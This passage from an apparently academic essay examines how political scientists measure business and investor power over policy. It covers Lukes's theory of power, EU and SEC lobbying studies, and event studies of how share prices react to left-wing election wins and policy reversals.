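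The evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers invited more than 600 people and got 63 responses in a year, the sample was not random, and most of the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Contrary to their expectations, the agency's independence from ministers made no difference to opinions on tax holidays. They asked what would attract investors, but didn't ask what an official would do if investors were certain to come.

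Elected politicians hold equally varied beliefs. *Tax Policy, Tax Competition and Fiscal Rules* (Janeba 2014) reports a survey that Janeba and Friedrich Heinemann conducted among members of Germany's national parliament in 2006 and 2007, while the country debated a cut in company taxes. They asked members to rate the importance of these taxes in firms' choice of location on a scale from 1 to 9. The average answer was 3.93 among members of the Left Party and 7.41 among the pro-market Free Democrats. Opinion also varied widely within parties, which votes in parliament would not have shown because of party discipline.

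Party was the strongest predictor of the answer, even though the question was about a fact. This makes it harder to separate fear from conviction by asking politicians what they feared. When a politician's views move to the right, his estimate of capital flight may rise too. If a Labour leader said in 1992 that investors would flee, that belief might have caused his change of mind or resulted from it.

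Janeba also ran a classroom game in which students acted as governments competing for capital. Left-leaning students chose significantly higher taxes on capital, although the standard prediction for such a game takes no account of players' politics. Political conviction can therefore affect policy even when the rules determine how capital responds.

### When fear turns into belief

Fear and conviction, treated so far as rival explanations, can both be true, because fear can produce conviction. Bachrach and Baratz describe a parent who enforces rules by threatening to spank a child. The child may eventually accept the rules, and the threat is then unnecessary. In their terms, power has become authority, because the child now complies for reasons that make sense to him.

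Something similar can happen to politicians who adapt to what they think possible. A spokesman who defends a cautious policy on television for five years has to find arguments for it, and will probably come to believe some of them even if nobody deceives him.

A party can also change its mind by replacing the people who make its policy. Bryan Gould, who favoured an active industrial policy, held the industry post until 1989, when Kinnock moved him and gave the post to Gordon Brown. Coates notes that Hay praises the policies of Gould and of Robin Cook, who held the post later, and so implies that the choice of personnel explains part of the retreat. Coates adds that Hay never says why more conservative leaders rose.

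Researchers can at least measure how much of a change came from replacement. Suppose that 14 of a party's 20 economic spokesmen support controls on capital in one year and only 6 do five years later. Among the twelve who served throughout, support fell from 8 to 5. The other eight, including 6 supporters, left and were replaced by eight newcomers, only 1 of whom supported controls. Conversion therefore accounts for 3 of the total fall of 8, and replacement for 5. This calculation doesn't show why the leader chose those newcomers. If he picked them to reassure investors, the party adjusted to an expected reaction even if every newcomer was sincere.

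Business can also persuade politicians directly. Around 1992 Labour's leaders held lunches with business people, which became known as the "prawn cocktail offensive". A banker at such a lunch might argue that a state investment bank would waste money, and then warn that his clients would sell sterling if Labour set one up. A shadow minister may find the argument more convincing because of the warning, and remember only the argument. Or he may accept the argument on its merits.

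Marsh, Akram and Birkett (2016) point out in *The Structural Power of Business* that Charles Lindblom attributed the power of business partly to its capacity to manipulate citizens' views, as well as to its control of investment. They think ideas can shape what people do without those people noticing. They ask how anyone could show that such power is at work when it can't be observed directly, but leave the question for another paper.

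### Lukes and the power to shape what people want

Steven Lukes had put this kind of influence at the centre of *Power: A Radical View*. Dahl had looked at who wins open disputes, and Bachrach and Baratz had added the power to keep disputes off the agenda. Lukes added what he called a third dimension, the power to shape people's beliefs and desires so that they never form a grievance. On this view, the absence of any disagreement between Labour and the City might be a result of the City's power over Labour.

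The main objection is that Lukes gives the analyst too much authority. An analyst who says that power has shaped a contented person's wishes against his interests has to know what his real interests are, and cannot rely on the person's own account of them. A socialist studying a converted Labour minister could conclude that bankers had misled him, while a free-market economist could conclude with equal confidence that he had escaped the influence of the trade unions.

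Lukes replied that people must decide for themselves what their interests are, but must be able to do so with some independence from whoever holds power over them. What they would choose is then partly an empirical question, because researchers can check whether people make new demands when control loosens, as it did in Czechoslovakia in 1968. In the book's second edition, in 2005, he gave up the idea that everyone has a single correct set of real interests and accepted that what counts as a real interest depends on what the analyst is trying to explain. He still insisted that power can mislead people, for example through censorship, and that saying so does not require special access to the truth.

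This reply works better for censorship than for Labour politicians' lunches with bankers in the City. The politicians could read whatever they liked, and without the bankers they would still have been influenced by unions, activists and one another, so there was no neutral setting in which to discover what they really wanted.

To measure constraint, though, we can ask more narrowly whether the same people would have reached the same beliefs if investors had been unable to move their money. This doesn't require us to judge whether the beliefs were good for them. The answer depends on how they came to hold those beliefs, which a historian can investigate by finding out when each person changed his mind, what he had read or heard, and whether he had already accepted the new policy as unavoidable. It could also help to compare the programmes of left-wing parties in many countries, some more exposed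 to mobile capital than others.

Something like the loosening that Lukes had in mind came in 2015, when Labour's members elected Jeremy Corbyn as leader. His 2017 manifesto promised a national investment bank and public ownership of water, energy and the railways. Ordinary members don't have to reassure bond traders, so their choice might show what the party wanted once fear of investors mattered less. But many of the people who voted for Corbyn had joined or registered that year, so their votes are weak evidence of what Kinnock's colleagues would have chosen in 1992.

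## Business lobbying in Brussels and Washington: what is missed by counting from the first draft

Tracing when each Labour politician changed his mind takes years for a single party. Researchers who study lobbying usually want to cover many decisions, so they set motives aside and measure *preference attainment*, how close the final law comes to what each group wanted. They still have to choose a starting point, because whether a company that gets half of what it asked for has done well depends on what it would otherwise have got.

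The best-known finding on lobbying in the European Union is that business tends to lose. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts EU laws. The Council, which represents national governments, then amends and adopts them, usually together with the elected European Parliament. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, studied 70 of the Commission's proposals from 2008 to 2010 and found that business did considerably worse than citizen groups, such as environmental and consumer organisations.

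### Putting lobbyists on a scale

For each proposal, the researchers asked Commission officials who had worked on it what the lobbyists had disagreed about, which produced 112 issues. On each issue, the officials put the two groups furthest apart at 0 and 100 and placed everyone else in relation to them. They also placed the outcome and the *reversion point*, where policy would have stood if no law had passed. The reversion point was nearly always the status quo. The data contain 1,043 positions taken by 461 companies, associations and other groups. Business accounts for 651 of the positions.

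One dispute was about how noisy car tyres could be. Tyre and car manufacturers opposed any tightening of the existing limits, which put them at 0 on the scale, the same position as the reversion point. Environmental groups, at 100, wanted a limit of 71 decibels for all car tyres. The law set limits of 70 to 74 decibels depending on the tyre's width, and the official placed this outcome at 75 on the scale.

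A group's success is the distance from its ideal (x) to the reversion point (R), minus the distance from its ideal to the outcome (O):

s = |x − R| − |x − O|

The manufacturers score 0 − 75, or −75, and the environmental groups score 100 − 25, or +75. The averages across all issues are less extreme but point the same way.

| | Business | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | −1.8 | 25.2 |
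| Gained more than 5 points | 39% | 65% |
| Lost more than 5 points | 44% | 12% |
| Average score, high-conflict issues | −8.7 | 28.1 |
| Average score, low-conflict issues | 9.6 | 15.8 |

A gap of about 20 points remained after Dür and colleagues allowed for factors such as a group's technical knowledge and its distance from the Commission's position. Business did better than citizen groups where Parliament had only a limited role, averaging 23.6 against 14.

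The scoring works against business, which wanted exactly the reversion point on 36% of its positions and so could score no higher than zero on them. The result held when the researchers repeated the analysis without the groups that wanted the reversion point. They also compared 251 of the officials' placements with what the groups had written in public consultations and found close agreement. This supports the placement of the groups' positions, but the reversion points and outcomes still depend on the officials' judgement.

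A high score doesn't prove that a group influenced anything, as the researchers acknowledge. They argue that if success were only luck, it would not vary systematically with the type of group. But luck in Brian Barry's sense can be systematic. The researchers themselves say that the Commission looks for things to regulate because new laws expand its role, and that citizen groups usually want regulation. Those groups could therefore do well on issue after issue because the Commission wants similar things.

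### A defeat worth 30 points

Suppose business wants no restriction, at 0 on the scale, and Commission officials want a rule at 80. The officials expect business to react badly, so they draft the rule at 40. Parliament then moves it to 50, and it becomes law. Anyone who counts from the draft will record a loss of 10 points for business, although officials had moved 40 points in its direction before Parliament saw the text.

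Dür and colleagues count from the reversion point, the policy that would apply if the proposal failed, rather than from the first draft. The scores for business show that whether this corrects the error depends on the law already in force.

| Counting from | Existing rule at 80 | No existing rule (0) |
|---|---|---|
| The draft, at 40 | −10 | −10 |
| The reversion point | +30 | −50 |
| What officials wanted, at 80 | +30 | +30 |

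If a strict rule already exists and the draft would loosen it, the reversion point gives business credit for the whole change. If there is no rule, the reversion point makes business look even weaker than the draft does. Most of the EU issues probably resemble the second case, since the median reversion point was 0. (The +30 in the bottom row assumes that a rule at 80 would have become law if officials had proposed it.)

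In the EU data, the choice of starting point reverses the comparison between business and citizen groups. The median position was 27 for business groups, 70 for the Commission and 100 for citizen groups, and the median outcome was 50. Measured from a reversion point of 0, a business group at 27 gains 4 points and a citizen group at 100 gains 50. Measured from the Commission's 70, the business group gains 20 and the citizen group loses 20. These are medians across many issues, so perhaps no single law followed this pattern. Business appears to lose mainly because new rules passed at all, and it seems to have recovered some ground between the Commission's position and the final law.

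Neither starting point shows what the Commission would have proposed if it had not been thinking about business. The researchers acknowledge that their study begins once there is a proposal, and that business may be quite successful at keeping issues off the agenda. If so, they write, they would have captured only "the struggle over the last chips on the table". Still, they note that business often flatly opposed the Commission's drafts, which suggests that other interests had shaped them too. This is reasonable evidence that business did not write the drafts. But it doesn't show that officials had conceded nothing, because a manufacturer who wants no rule will oppose a weak draft as well as a strict one.

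They also point out that business did worse than citizen groups even among groups equally distant from the Commission's position. That comparison takes the Commission's position as given, but the question here is how the Commission arrived at it.

Their own theory gives a reason to expect concessions before the draft. They argue that the Commission proposes a change only when it sees enough support for governments and Parliament to accept it. Of the 125 proposals it introduced in 2008 under the main legislative procedure, 108 had passed through it by the time they wrote, and only 8 had lapsed or been withdrawn. The Commission resembles the president in Bachrach and Baratz's example, who wins every vote by sending Congress only acceptable bills. The opponents it fears may be governments or voters as well as business.

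The data leave out proposals that the Commission never made. If business got six of ten planned rules dropped and lost badly on the other four, the data would contain only the four defeats. The scale also leaves out what groups wanted but didn't ask for, because 100 is the most that any lobby group asked for. Environmental groups that privately wanted a tyre noise limit below 71 decibels, but asked for 71 because they thought it was the lowest they could get, would score as more successful than they felt.

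Marshall, Dür and Bernhagen's *From REACH to the Regulation of Financial Services* later listed the agenda problem first among three objections to their finding. Dür, Marshall and Bernhagen's *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union* (2019) reached a somewhat milder conclusion, that business has no more influence on EU policy than other interests do.

### The first draft as evidence

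The political scientist Kevin Young sought to explain the first draft itself. In *Not by structure alone* (2015), he examined how firms reacted to policy proposals in US securities regulation and, separately, how far they got what they wanted as those proposals became policy.

Young introduced the term *structural prominence* for the economic standing that might give a firm or industry structural power. *The Structural Power of Business as a Causal Hypothesis* (Young 2016) explains that researchers who call a bank structurally powerful because it is large have assumed the effect they ought to be testing. Prominence can be measured without looking at policy, for example by a firm's assets, revenue, number of employees or place in the network of companies that own shares in one another. Firms are so unequal in size that a few stand out on almost any such measure. If structural power exists,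 officials should accommodate those few more than the rest, and if they don't, the firms are prominent but not powerful.

A firm's reaction to a first draft is useful evidence because the firm could not yet have won any changes through the formal comment process. If officials wrote the draft with the largest firms in mind, those firms should have less to complain about than smaller ones. Young found positive evidence of structural power in the initial proposals, but its role later in the process was weaker and depended more on circumstances. Firms did best when structural and instrumental power were combined.

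Anticipated reactions should produce this pattern, but it could also come from private lobbying before the draft or from officials who sincerely agreed with the largest firms. Reactions are themselves strategic, so a bank that is happy with a draft may still complain in the hope of getting more, which would hide some of the accommodation Young was looking for. The comparison also can't detect concessions that pleased prominent and obscure firms equally, just as Crenson's couldn't detect fear that Gary and East Chicago shared.

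### Sixty-five thousand letters

A much larger study of American rules supports the idea that the first draft matters more than later changes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, must publish most rules in draft and invite comments before adopting them. Chuck Downing, Gabriel Pündrich and Gabriel Voelcker used a language model to read more than 65,000 comment letters on 417 rules that the SEC proposed between 1995 and 2024 (*Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026).

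The researchers matched each answer in a letter to the question the SEC had asked and checked whether it agreed with the draft. Firms agreed with the draft 64% of the time and retail investors 39%. Among answers to the same question, firms were 7.9 percentage points more likely than the average letter writer to agree with the draft. For provisions that the SEC went on to adopt, firms' advantage was only 1.2 points, so someone who looked only at adopted provisions would conclude that firms had hardly any advantage.

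When the SEC dropped a provision, firms were 8.8 points less likely than average to have wanted that outcome. This probably follows in large part from the first result, since a group that likes the drafts will be disappointed more often when the SEC drops something from them.

Firms that met SEC officials were about 7.2 points more likely to agree with the proposals. These meetings could explain part of the early advantage even if officials did not anticipate firms' reactions, or officials may meet people they already agree with. Downing et al. measured agreement rather than influence, and they note that contacts before the proposal also matter.

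### When officials ask for more than they want

Counting from the draft can also exaggerate business power. If officials want a rule at 50 but propose 70 to leave room for concessions, business will appear to gain 20 points without having changed the result.

This possibility complicates the evidence that firms win substantial changes after the first draft. *Comments that Count* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines 25 SEC rules on corporate governance and more than 6,600 letters about them. Over 96% of public companies' letters favoured managers, for example by asking for less oversight of their decisions. The paper traces each material change between the draft and the final rule to the letters the SEC cited when explaining it. On average, a company's letter was associated with 0.35 more favourable changes, net of unfavourable ones, than an academic's letter. This difference is large,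 at about three quarters of a standard deviation.

Du and colleagues doubt that the SEC had planned these retreats. If it had, and investors knew, share prices should not have reacted much to the final rules. But when the SEC cited a company's letter in making a change that favoured managers, the company's shares lost about 0.7% relative to the market over three days. This suggests that investors learned something new. It doesn't rule out a padded draft, because investors could have expected the SEC to retreat somewhere without knowing which provisions it would give up.

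Officials may have made some of the changes because they anticipated how judges, rather than investors, would react. Federal appeals courts struck down an SEC rule on share buybacks in 2023 and another on private fund advisers in 2024. Du and colleagues suggest that the SEC may pay more attention to companies that can afford to sue. Officials can therefore still adjust to reactions they fear after the first draft.

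The estimate of business power thus depends on when measurement starts, and starting earlier does not always raise it. Counting from the first draft understates business power when officials had already softened the draft to avoid opposition, and overstates it when they had added provisions they expected to give up. In Chile's 2001 tax reform, for instance, most of the gap between the finance minister's ideal and the law arose before anyone made a proposal.

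### Looking behind the draft

Documents from before a proposal can sometimes show what was left out of it. *Firm Lobbying in the European Union* reports that in 2014 the Commission was considering stricter car emissions tests, including tests at high speed. Volkswagen told the Commission in an email that topics such as cold starts and high speed "must be deleted". The Commission left the high-speed test out of its proposal, and the email became public only through freedom of information requests. The order of events doesn't prove that the email was decisive, but a researcher who started with the proposal would not have known that the test had been considered.

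Researchers agree less about who usually wins at this stage. India Education Diary's *Multinationals have a major influence on the European political agenda* reports research by the political scientist Marcel Hanegraaff, who argues that companies concentrate on getting issues onto the EU's agenda while non-governmental organisations lobby on issues already there. He thinks influence over the agenda carries far more weight. By contrast, Stevens's *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting* finds that citizen groups are more likely than business to influence what gets onto or stays off the agenda, especially when they attract media attention.

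The contents of a draft may also depend on whom officials know. Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall argue in *Information or Context* that a lobby group's information does more to bring the Commission's position closer to the group's when the two belong to the same policy community. This influence would be persuasion rather than fear, though the two may be as hard to tell apart in Brussels as they were at Labour's lunches with bankers.

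To tell them apart, researchers would need successive versions of a text, from the first internal note through any consultation draft to the formal proposal, and the officials' reasons for each change. The Commission's impact assessments help a little, since they list options that officials considered and rejected. But these records, like Fairfield's interviews in Chile, can reveal only options that somebody once considered, such as the high-speed test.

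## Election results and share prices: what market reactions reveal about the limits of policy

Interviews and internal papers can show that officials feared investors, but they rarely show whether the fear was justified, which was the main point on which Wickham-Jones and Hay disagreed. Share prices offer some evidence on this. If investors expect a new government to reduce profits, they will pay less for shares as soon as they learn it has won, often months before it can change any law.

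### From a price change to an effect

An *event study* estimates the effect of an event, such as an election result or a tax announcement, from the change in asset prices around it. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay 1997) sets out the usual procedure.

Suppose a party that has promised a special tax on utilities wins an election, and a water company's shares fall by 5% the next day. The whole market fell by 2% that day, so the tax may not explain all of the 5%. To work out what the shares would normally have done, a researcher takes a period before the event, perhaps 120 or 250 trading days, and estimates how the company's return moves with the market's:

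normal return = α + β × market return

If α is 0 and β is 0.8, the normal return for that day is −1.6%. The *abnormal return* is the actual return minus the normal one, or −3.4%. If the abnormal returns on the next two days are −0.8% and +0.2%, the three days add up to a cumulative abnormal return of −4.0%.

The researcher then compares this figure with the usual variation. If the company's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 1% a day, and one day's return doesn't affect the next, the standard deviation over three days is about 1.7% (1% times the square root of 3). A fall of 4.0% is 2.3 times as large, and a change of that size would happen by chance about one time in fifty.

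MacKinlay applies the method to 600 earnings announcements by 30 large American companies. When companies announced better earnings than analysts had forecast, their shares had an average abnormal return of almost 1% that day, more than nine times the standard error. But the shares had already gained about 1% over the previous twenty days, so roughly half the rise came before the announcement.

MacKinlay also warns that a test based on one event is unlikely to be useful, because a single price change can have many causes. Elections are also hard to study because a new government may affect nearly every company in the country, so subtracting the national market's return also subtracts most of the effect. Studies of elections therefore often use the raw change in the national index, or subtract the change in other countries' markets over the same period. A tax on the largest AI companies would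 raise the same problem if those companies made up much of the index.

### Correcting for what investors expected

Investors usually have a fair idea of who will win an election, so the price on the day before already reflects part of the effect. Let L be the value of shares if the left wins, C their value if it loses, and p the chance that investors give the left. Ignoring any extra return that investors want for bearing risk, the price before the vote is:

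pL + (1 − p)C

If the left wins, the price moves to L. The jump is therefore:

L − [pL + (1 − p)C] = (1 − p)(L − C)

To recover the full difference between the two outcomes, the researcher divides the change in share prices by 1 − p, where p is the probability investors had given the actual result. If prices fall 3% after a left-wing victory that investors had given a 50% chance, the implied full effect is a 6% fall. The same 3% fall implies a full effect of 3.75% if the probability was 20%, and 30% if it was 90%. When investors were nearly certain of the result, a small error in p can greatly change the estimate.

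One way to find p is to use a *prediction market*, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract that pays $10 sells for $5.50, traders think the event is about 55% likely. Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2007), in *Partisan impacts on the economy*, combined prices from such a market with share prices on the day of the 2004 US presidential election. At about 3 p.m., leaked exit polls wrongly suggested that John Kerry was beating George W. Bush. Bush's chance of winning fell by about 30 percentage points, and futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 0.7%. During the count that night, his chance rose by about 65 points and the futures rose by 1.3%.

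Each movement gives an estimate of how much more shares were worth under Bush than under Kerry. Dividing 0.7% by 0.30 gives 2.3%, and dividing 1.3% by 0.65 gives 2.0%.

The false exit polls were useful because they changed investors' expectations for a reason unrelated to the economy. Share prices and Bush's chances had risen and fallen together over the previous 17 months, but a strong economy helps both companies and a sitting president. Snowberg and colleagues found that estimates of Bush's effect on share prices based on those months were about ten times too large.

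Their finding casts doubt on an estimate for the British election of 1992, which Labour lost. The political scientist Michael Herron found that British shares tended to fall when the odds of a Labour victory rose, and inferred that a Labour government would have reduced share prices by 5% to 11%. If bad economic news was hurting both share prices and the Conservatives, his estimate is too high.

In *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies*, Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2011) later asked what a researcher without a prediction market might have concluded about the Bush election. They combined nine reasonable measurement periods with three guesses at Bush's initial chance of winning. The 27 resulting estimates ranged from −7.5% to 12.8%, and only one matched their own estimate of 2.1%.

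Averaging over many elections doesn't remove the error. Pedro Santa-Clara and Rossen Valkanov studied US presidential elections from 1928 to 1996 and found no significant difference between the parties. Their method in effect gave the Republican a 50% chance every time, so it treated Bill Clinton's re-election in 1996, which almost everyone expected, as being as surprising as Harry Truman's in 1948. When Snowberg and colleagues used historical betting odds instead, they found that a Republican victory raised share prices by 3.0%.

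Other news can also distort the result. In the congressional elections of 2006, Democrats won the House of Representatives, and the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, resigned the next day. A researcher who stopped measuring before the resignation could have concluded that the Democrats' House victory cut share prices by over 2%. A researcher who stopped after it could have concluded that the victory raised them by over 2%. Snowberg and colleagues found no significant effect.

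### Narrow wins and narrow losses

Few elections have had a busy prediction market, but researchers can do without one by comparing close results. Girardi (2020), in *Partisan Shocks and Financial Markets*, examined 758 national elections from 1945 to 2018 and compared narrow left-wing wins with narrow left-wing losses.

Suppose that a left-wing victory would make shares worth 6% less than a defeat would, and that investors give the left a 50% chance. Prices then fall by 3% if it narrowly wins and rise by 3% if it narrowly loses, a gap of 6%. If investors give it only a 30% chance, prices fall by 4.2% or rise by 1.8%, and the gap is still 6%. The researcher doesn't need to know what chance investors gave the left, provided that it was on average the same before narrow wins as before narrow losses. Girardi's *Online Appendix for Partisan shocks and financial markets* explains that the method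 would fail if investors could foresee even the closest results. Prices would then not react to the results, and the estimate would be zero whatever the true effect.

Close results have another advantage. Investors can infer from a landslide for the left that voters have moved left, which may affect later elections too. They learn almost the same thing about voters from a party's narrow win as from its narrow loss, so the difference in share prices is more likely to reflect who will govern.

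Girardi found that a narrow left-wing victory reduced share prices by 12 to 15 percentage points over about two months, compared with a narrow defeat. The effect was about 10 points for presidential elections and 18 for parliamentary ones. The parliamentary estimate is less direct because left-wing parties with a majority of seats don't always govern together. Winning a narrow majority raised the chance of a left-led government by only about 30 percentage points. Girardi scaled up the price difference to allow for this, so a raw difference of 5 points would become an effect of about 17.

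Girardi's 2018 draft of *Partisan Shocks and Financial Markets* used a larger sample of 929 elections and gives more detail on timing. Share prices fell by 5 to 7 points on the first trading day. The domestic currency lost about 10% against the dollar over three months, though this effect came almost entirely from developing countries. Famous shocks such as the victories of Salvador Allende in Chile in 1970 and François Mitterrand in France in 1981 account for part of the average. When Girardi left out the most influential elections, the effects on shares and currencies shrank but remained statistically significant.

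These effects are much larger than the 2% or 3% found in the United States, perhaps because Democrats and Republicans differed less over economic policy than parties elsewhere. In the published results, the reaction was twice as strong when the left's programme was more interventionist than the median, and four times as strong in developing countries as in rich ones.

### Where the effect fades or never appears

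Girardi's draft does not clearly establish how long the effect lasts. On average, share prices recovered at least part of their losses within a year, but the estimates at that point are too imprecise to rule out either large gains or large losses. The fall seemed to last longer in developing countries and after elections with a more radical left, but those estimates are also very imprecise.

A recovery in share prices after an election could mean that investors had overreacted or that the new government gave way to them. Gabriel Boric, a left-wing former student leader, won Chile's presidency in December 2021, and the markets fell. He then chose as finance minister the head of the central bank, Mario Marcel, who had been budget director under Ricardo Lagos. Girardi (2022), in *Chile's markets fell after people elected a leftist president. That's not unusual*, calls the appointment "a classic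 move to reassure markets". If share prices recover after such a move, someone who looks only at the index a year later may conclude that investors had little effect on policy, even though that effect partly caused the recovery.

Sattler (2013), in *Do Markets Punish Left Governments?*, studied 205 elections since the 1950s and found more persistent effects, but only where political constraints, such as a need for other parties' consent, did little to limit a new government. In these countries, shares fell considerably after the left won and rose after the right won, and these effects grew stronger as investors learned more about who would be in the government. The effects disappeared where constraints were high.

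Sattler argues that investors have less reason to care who wins if the winner can't do much. In Chile in 2000, investors who knew the Senate could block a large increase in the corporate tax had little reason to sell shares just because Lagos had won. The stock market in such a country can therefore be calm while the government has very little room to choose policy. If presidents and cabinets in developing countries tend to face fewer checks, Sattler's result may also help explain why Girardi found larger effects there, but those countries differ from rich ones in many other ways.

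Bond-market crises are the most visible form of investor pressure on governments, yet Girardi found that government bond yields hardly reacted to left-wing victories, even when the left was more interventionist. Bondholders may not mind the left. In the United States in 2004, for example, investors expected slightly higher yields under Bush, which Snowberg and colleagues connect to larger deficits. Or bondholders may expect left-wing governments to restrain themselves. The Loop's *Left-wing austerity during international crises* reports that left-wing governments in rich democracies ran tighter budgets than right-wing ones in the crises of the early 1990s and after 2008, and attributes this to pressure from financial markets.

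### What a fall in share prices measures

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so a policy can lower its price without damaging the economy. Suppose a government raises the corporate tax from 20% to 25%, and companies invest, produce and earn as much before tax as they would have otherwise. Shareholders used to keep 80 of every 100 in profits and now keep 75, a loss of 6.25%. If investors had not expected the increase and think it will last, share prices should fall by about that much, reflecting the extra tax the government meant to collect. Only a larger fall would suggest that investors also expected lost output, more taxes later, or something else harmful to profits.

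Snowberg and colleagues make a similar point about the rise in share prices under Bush. Investors may have expected faster growth, but they may also have expected policies that favoured capital over labour, or existing firms over new competitors. A president's effect on share prices can therefore differ from their effect on economic welfare.

Share prices are also a poor guide to whether firms will leave. If a water company and a software company face the same new tax, the water company can't move its pipes, so its shareholders bear the full cost. The software company can shift much of its business abroad at little cost, so its shares barely fall. A government worried about losing jobs and revenue has more to fear from the software company, although an event study would find a larger effect on the water company. Because a large fall indicates how much owners stand to lose from a policy, it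 may predict lobbying better than it predicts disinvestment.

Investors can also misjudge the future. Ben-David, in *The (Missing) Relation Between Acquisition Announcement Returns and Value Creation* (2026), summarises a study of more than 47,000 takeovers between 1980 and 2018. The change in the buyer's share price at the announcement had essentially no relation to the takeover's outcome, measured by later write-downs, operating performance and whether the deal went through.

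The main reason seems to be that an announcement gives investors information about the buyer as well as the deal. When Microsoft bought CyberX for $160 million in 2020, its shares rose by about 2%. If the deal alone caused the rise, it added $33.5 billion to Microsoft's value. Ben-David thinks investors were mostly revising their opinion of Microsoft. Share-price reactions to tax announcements have the same weakness. A finance minister who unexpectedly raises taxes may also reveal that the public finances are worse than investors thought, and share prices would fall for both reasons.

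Measuring the economy directly is a better way to find out how elections affect it. *Electoral Turnovers* (2025) examines national elections since 1945 and finds that countries tend to do better after a change of government, on measures that include human development. It compares new governments with re-elected ones rather than left with right, so it doesn't show whether the investors in Girardi's sample were wrong to sell. But it does address whether citizens became better off, which share prices cannot establish.

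Share prices also do not show how officials respond. Girardi acknowledges in the draft that the paper does not address whether parties shape their programmes with investors' reaction in mind. If they do, researchers are measuring reactions to programmes that parties have already adjusted.

### A programme that would cost 12%

Suppose shares will be worth 100 if the left loses the next election. The left would like to adopt a programme that would reduce their value to 88, but its leaders fear the reaction and choose a milder one that would reduce their value to 94. Investors give the left a 50% chance of winning with either programme.

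| Left's programme | Value before the vote | Value after the left wins | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94 | 88 | 6 |
| Milder | 97 | 94 | 3 |
| Identical to its rival's | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The party runs on the milder programme and wins, and shares fall by 3 points. A researcher divides by 0.5 to correct for what investors had already priced in, and concludes that the full effect is 6 points. This is correct for the programme that voters saw, but the party's leaders had feared a fall of 12 points from the original one. The estimate leaves out the effect of the policies they dropped before the election.

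Share prices would not have moved if the party had been frightened enough to copy its rival's programme. They also would not have moved if investors had never cared about the party's plans. An observer therefore could not tell from unchanged prices whether the party was completely constrained or not constrained at all.

Moderation can reduce the visible fall in share prices by more than it reduces the programme's cost to investors. If a milder programme halves that cost from 12 points to 6 and also raises the left's chance of winning from 40% to 60%, the fall on its victory shrinks by two-thirds, from 7.2 points (60% of 12) to 2.4 (40% of 6).

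The missing 6 points might show up in share prices before the election. If news of the milder programme surprises investors on a particular day, shares rise from 94 to 97. Dividing those 3 points by the left's 50% chance of winning gives 6, and adding the effect measured on election night gives the original 12. But parties seldom change course in one day. Labour's policy review took several years, and investors could read about it in the newspapers throughout. A researcher who wants to know how far a party moved may learn more from comparing its successive manifestos than from share prices.

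Brazil's 2002 election comes closer to the example. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, a former trade union leader who had once called for Brazil to repudiate its foreign debt, led the polls, and the country's currency and share prices fell sharply. In June he published a letter promising to respect Brazil's contracts. Girardi cites Lula's turn to the centre as an example of how markets can constrain democratic politics. Most of this happened before the October vote, so a study that began the day before the election would have missed it.

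The same problem affects Herron's estimate for 1992. Even if he was right that a Labour government would have reduced British share prices by 5% to 11%, that drop reflects what investors expected from the cautious programme on which Labour fought the election. Investors would presumably have disliked the 1987 programme more, but we can't tell from the 1992 figures how much more.

Girardi found that investors reacted about twice as strongly to the more interventionist half of programmes, which gives a rough idea of how much moderation softens the reaction. But parties that expect a severe reaction have the most reason to moderate, so the remaining radical programmes may come disproportionately from parties that had less to fear. In that case, the comparison understates the reaction the cautious parties would have faced had they not moderated. It could also overstate the effect of a radical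 programme if some parties are radical because their countries are in crisis, when share prices are volatile anyway.

### Surprises, leaks and reversals

A party that expects to lose has less reason to moderate its programme to reassure investors, so an unexpected victory can show how investors react to an unmoderated programme. Girardi and Bowles (2017) studied the socialist Allende's election victory in Chile in 1970. Polls had predicted a fairly comfortable win for the conservative Jorge Alessandri, but Allende came first with 36.6% of the vote to Alessandri's 35.3%. On the first trading day afterwards, share prices in Santiago fell by 22%.

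Even the 22% fall in share prices understates the full effect of Allende's election, because he had no majority and Congress still had to confirm him as president. If investors had given him a 20% chance of becoming president before the election and 80% after it, the full effect would be 22% divided by 0.6, or about 37%. Those probabilities are guesses, but Girardi's draft reports that Allende's election eventually reduced average share prices by as much as half.

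Girardi and Bowles found that nearly all kinds of company lost value and attributed the fall to a general weakening of property rights, so these numbers should not be applied to a modest tax increase. Surprise victories solve the problem of anticipated reactions only if the party itself was surprised. A party that privately expects to win may moderate even if it is polling badly. One that has given up hope of winning may publish promises it would never keep, and investors will discount them.

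Leaks may be more useful because they can expose a plan before officials have softened it, letting a researcher measure the reaction to something close to a government's sincere preference. But the plan needs a real chance of becoming law. When Labour's draft manifesto leaked in May 2017, the party was far behind in the polls. If investors gave it a 10% chance of winning, even a plan that would cut share prices by 12% if Labour won should have moved them by only about 1% when it leaked, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's trading.

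The source of a leak matters too. The 2004 exit polls came close to a natural experiment because their error was unrelated to companies' prospects, but people usually leak tax plans for a reason. An opponent may choose the most alarming version, and a minister may leak a plan to see how investors react. If they react badly and the minister drops the plan, the researcher has observed an anticipated reaction as it happens, though investors who suspect such a test will sell less.

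Governments sometimes formally announce a policy and then retreat. On 2 April 2025, President Donald Trump announced tariffs on imports from most countries. The S&P 500 fell by about 12% over the next four trading days. On 9 April, Trump suspended most of the higher rates for 90 days, and the index rose by 9.5% that day, recovering about two thirds of the loss. He told reporters that he had been watching the bond market, which observers could not have learned from prices alone.

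Completely withdrawing a policy should raise share prices by more than its announcement lowered them, because the withdrawal also removes the risk that investors had already priced in before the announcement. Suppose a policy would cost shareholders 12 points, and its announcement raises the chance that it will take effect from 30% to 80%. Prices fall by 6 points. If the government then abandons the policy for good, they rise by 9.6 points. When Trump partly retreated on tariffs in April 2025, prices rose by less than they had fallen, probably because he kept a 10% tariff on most countries and raised the rate on Chinese goods.

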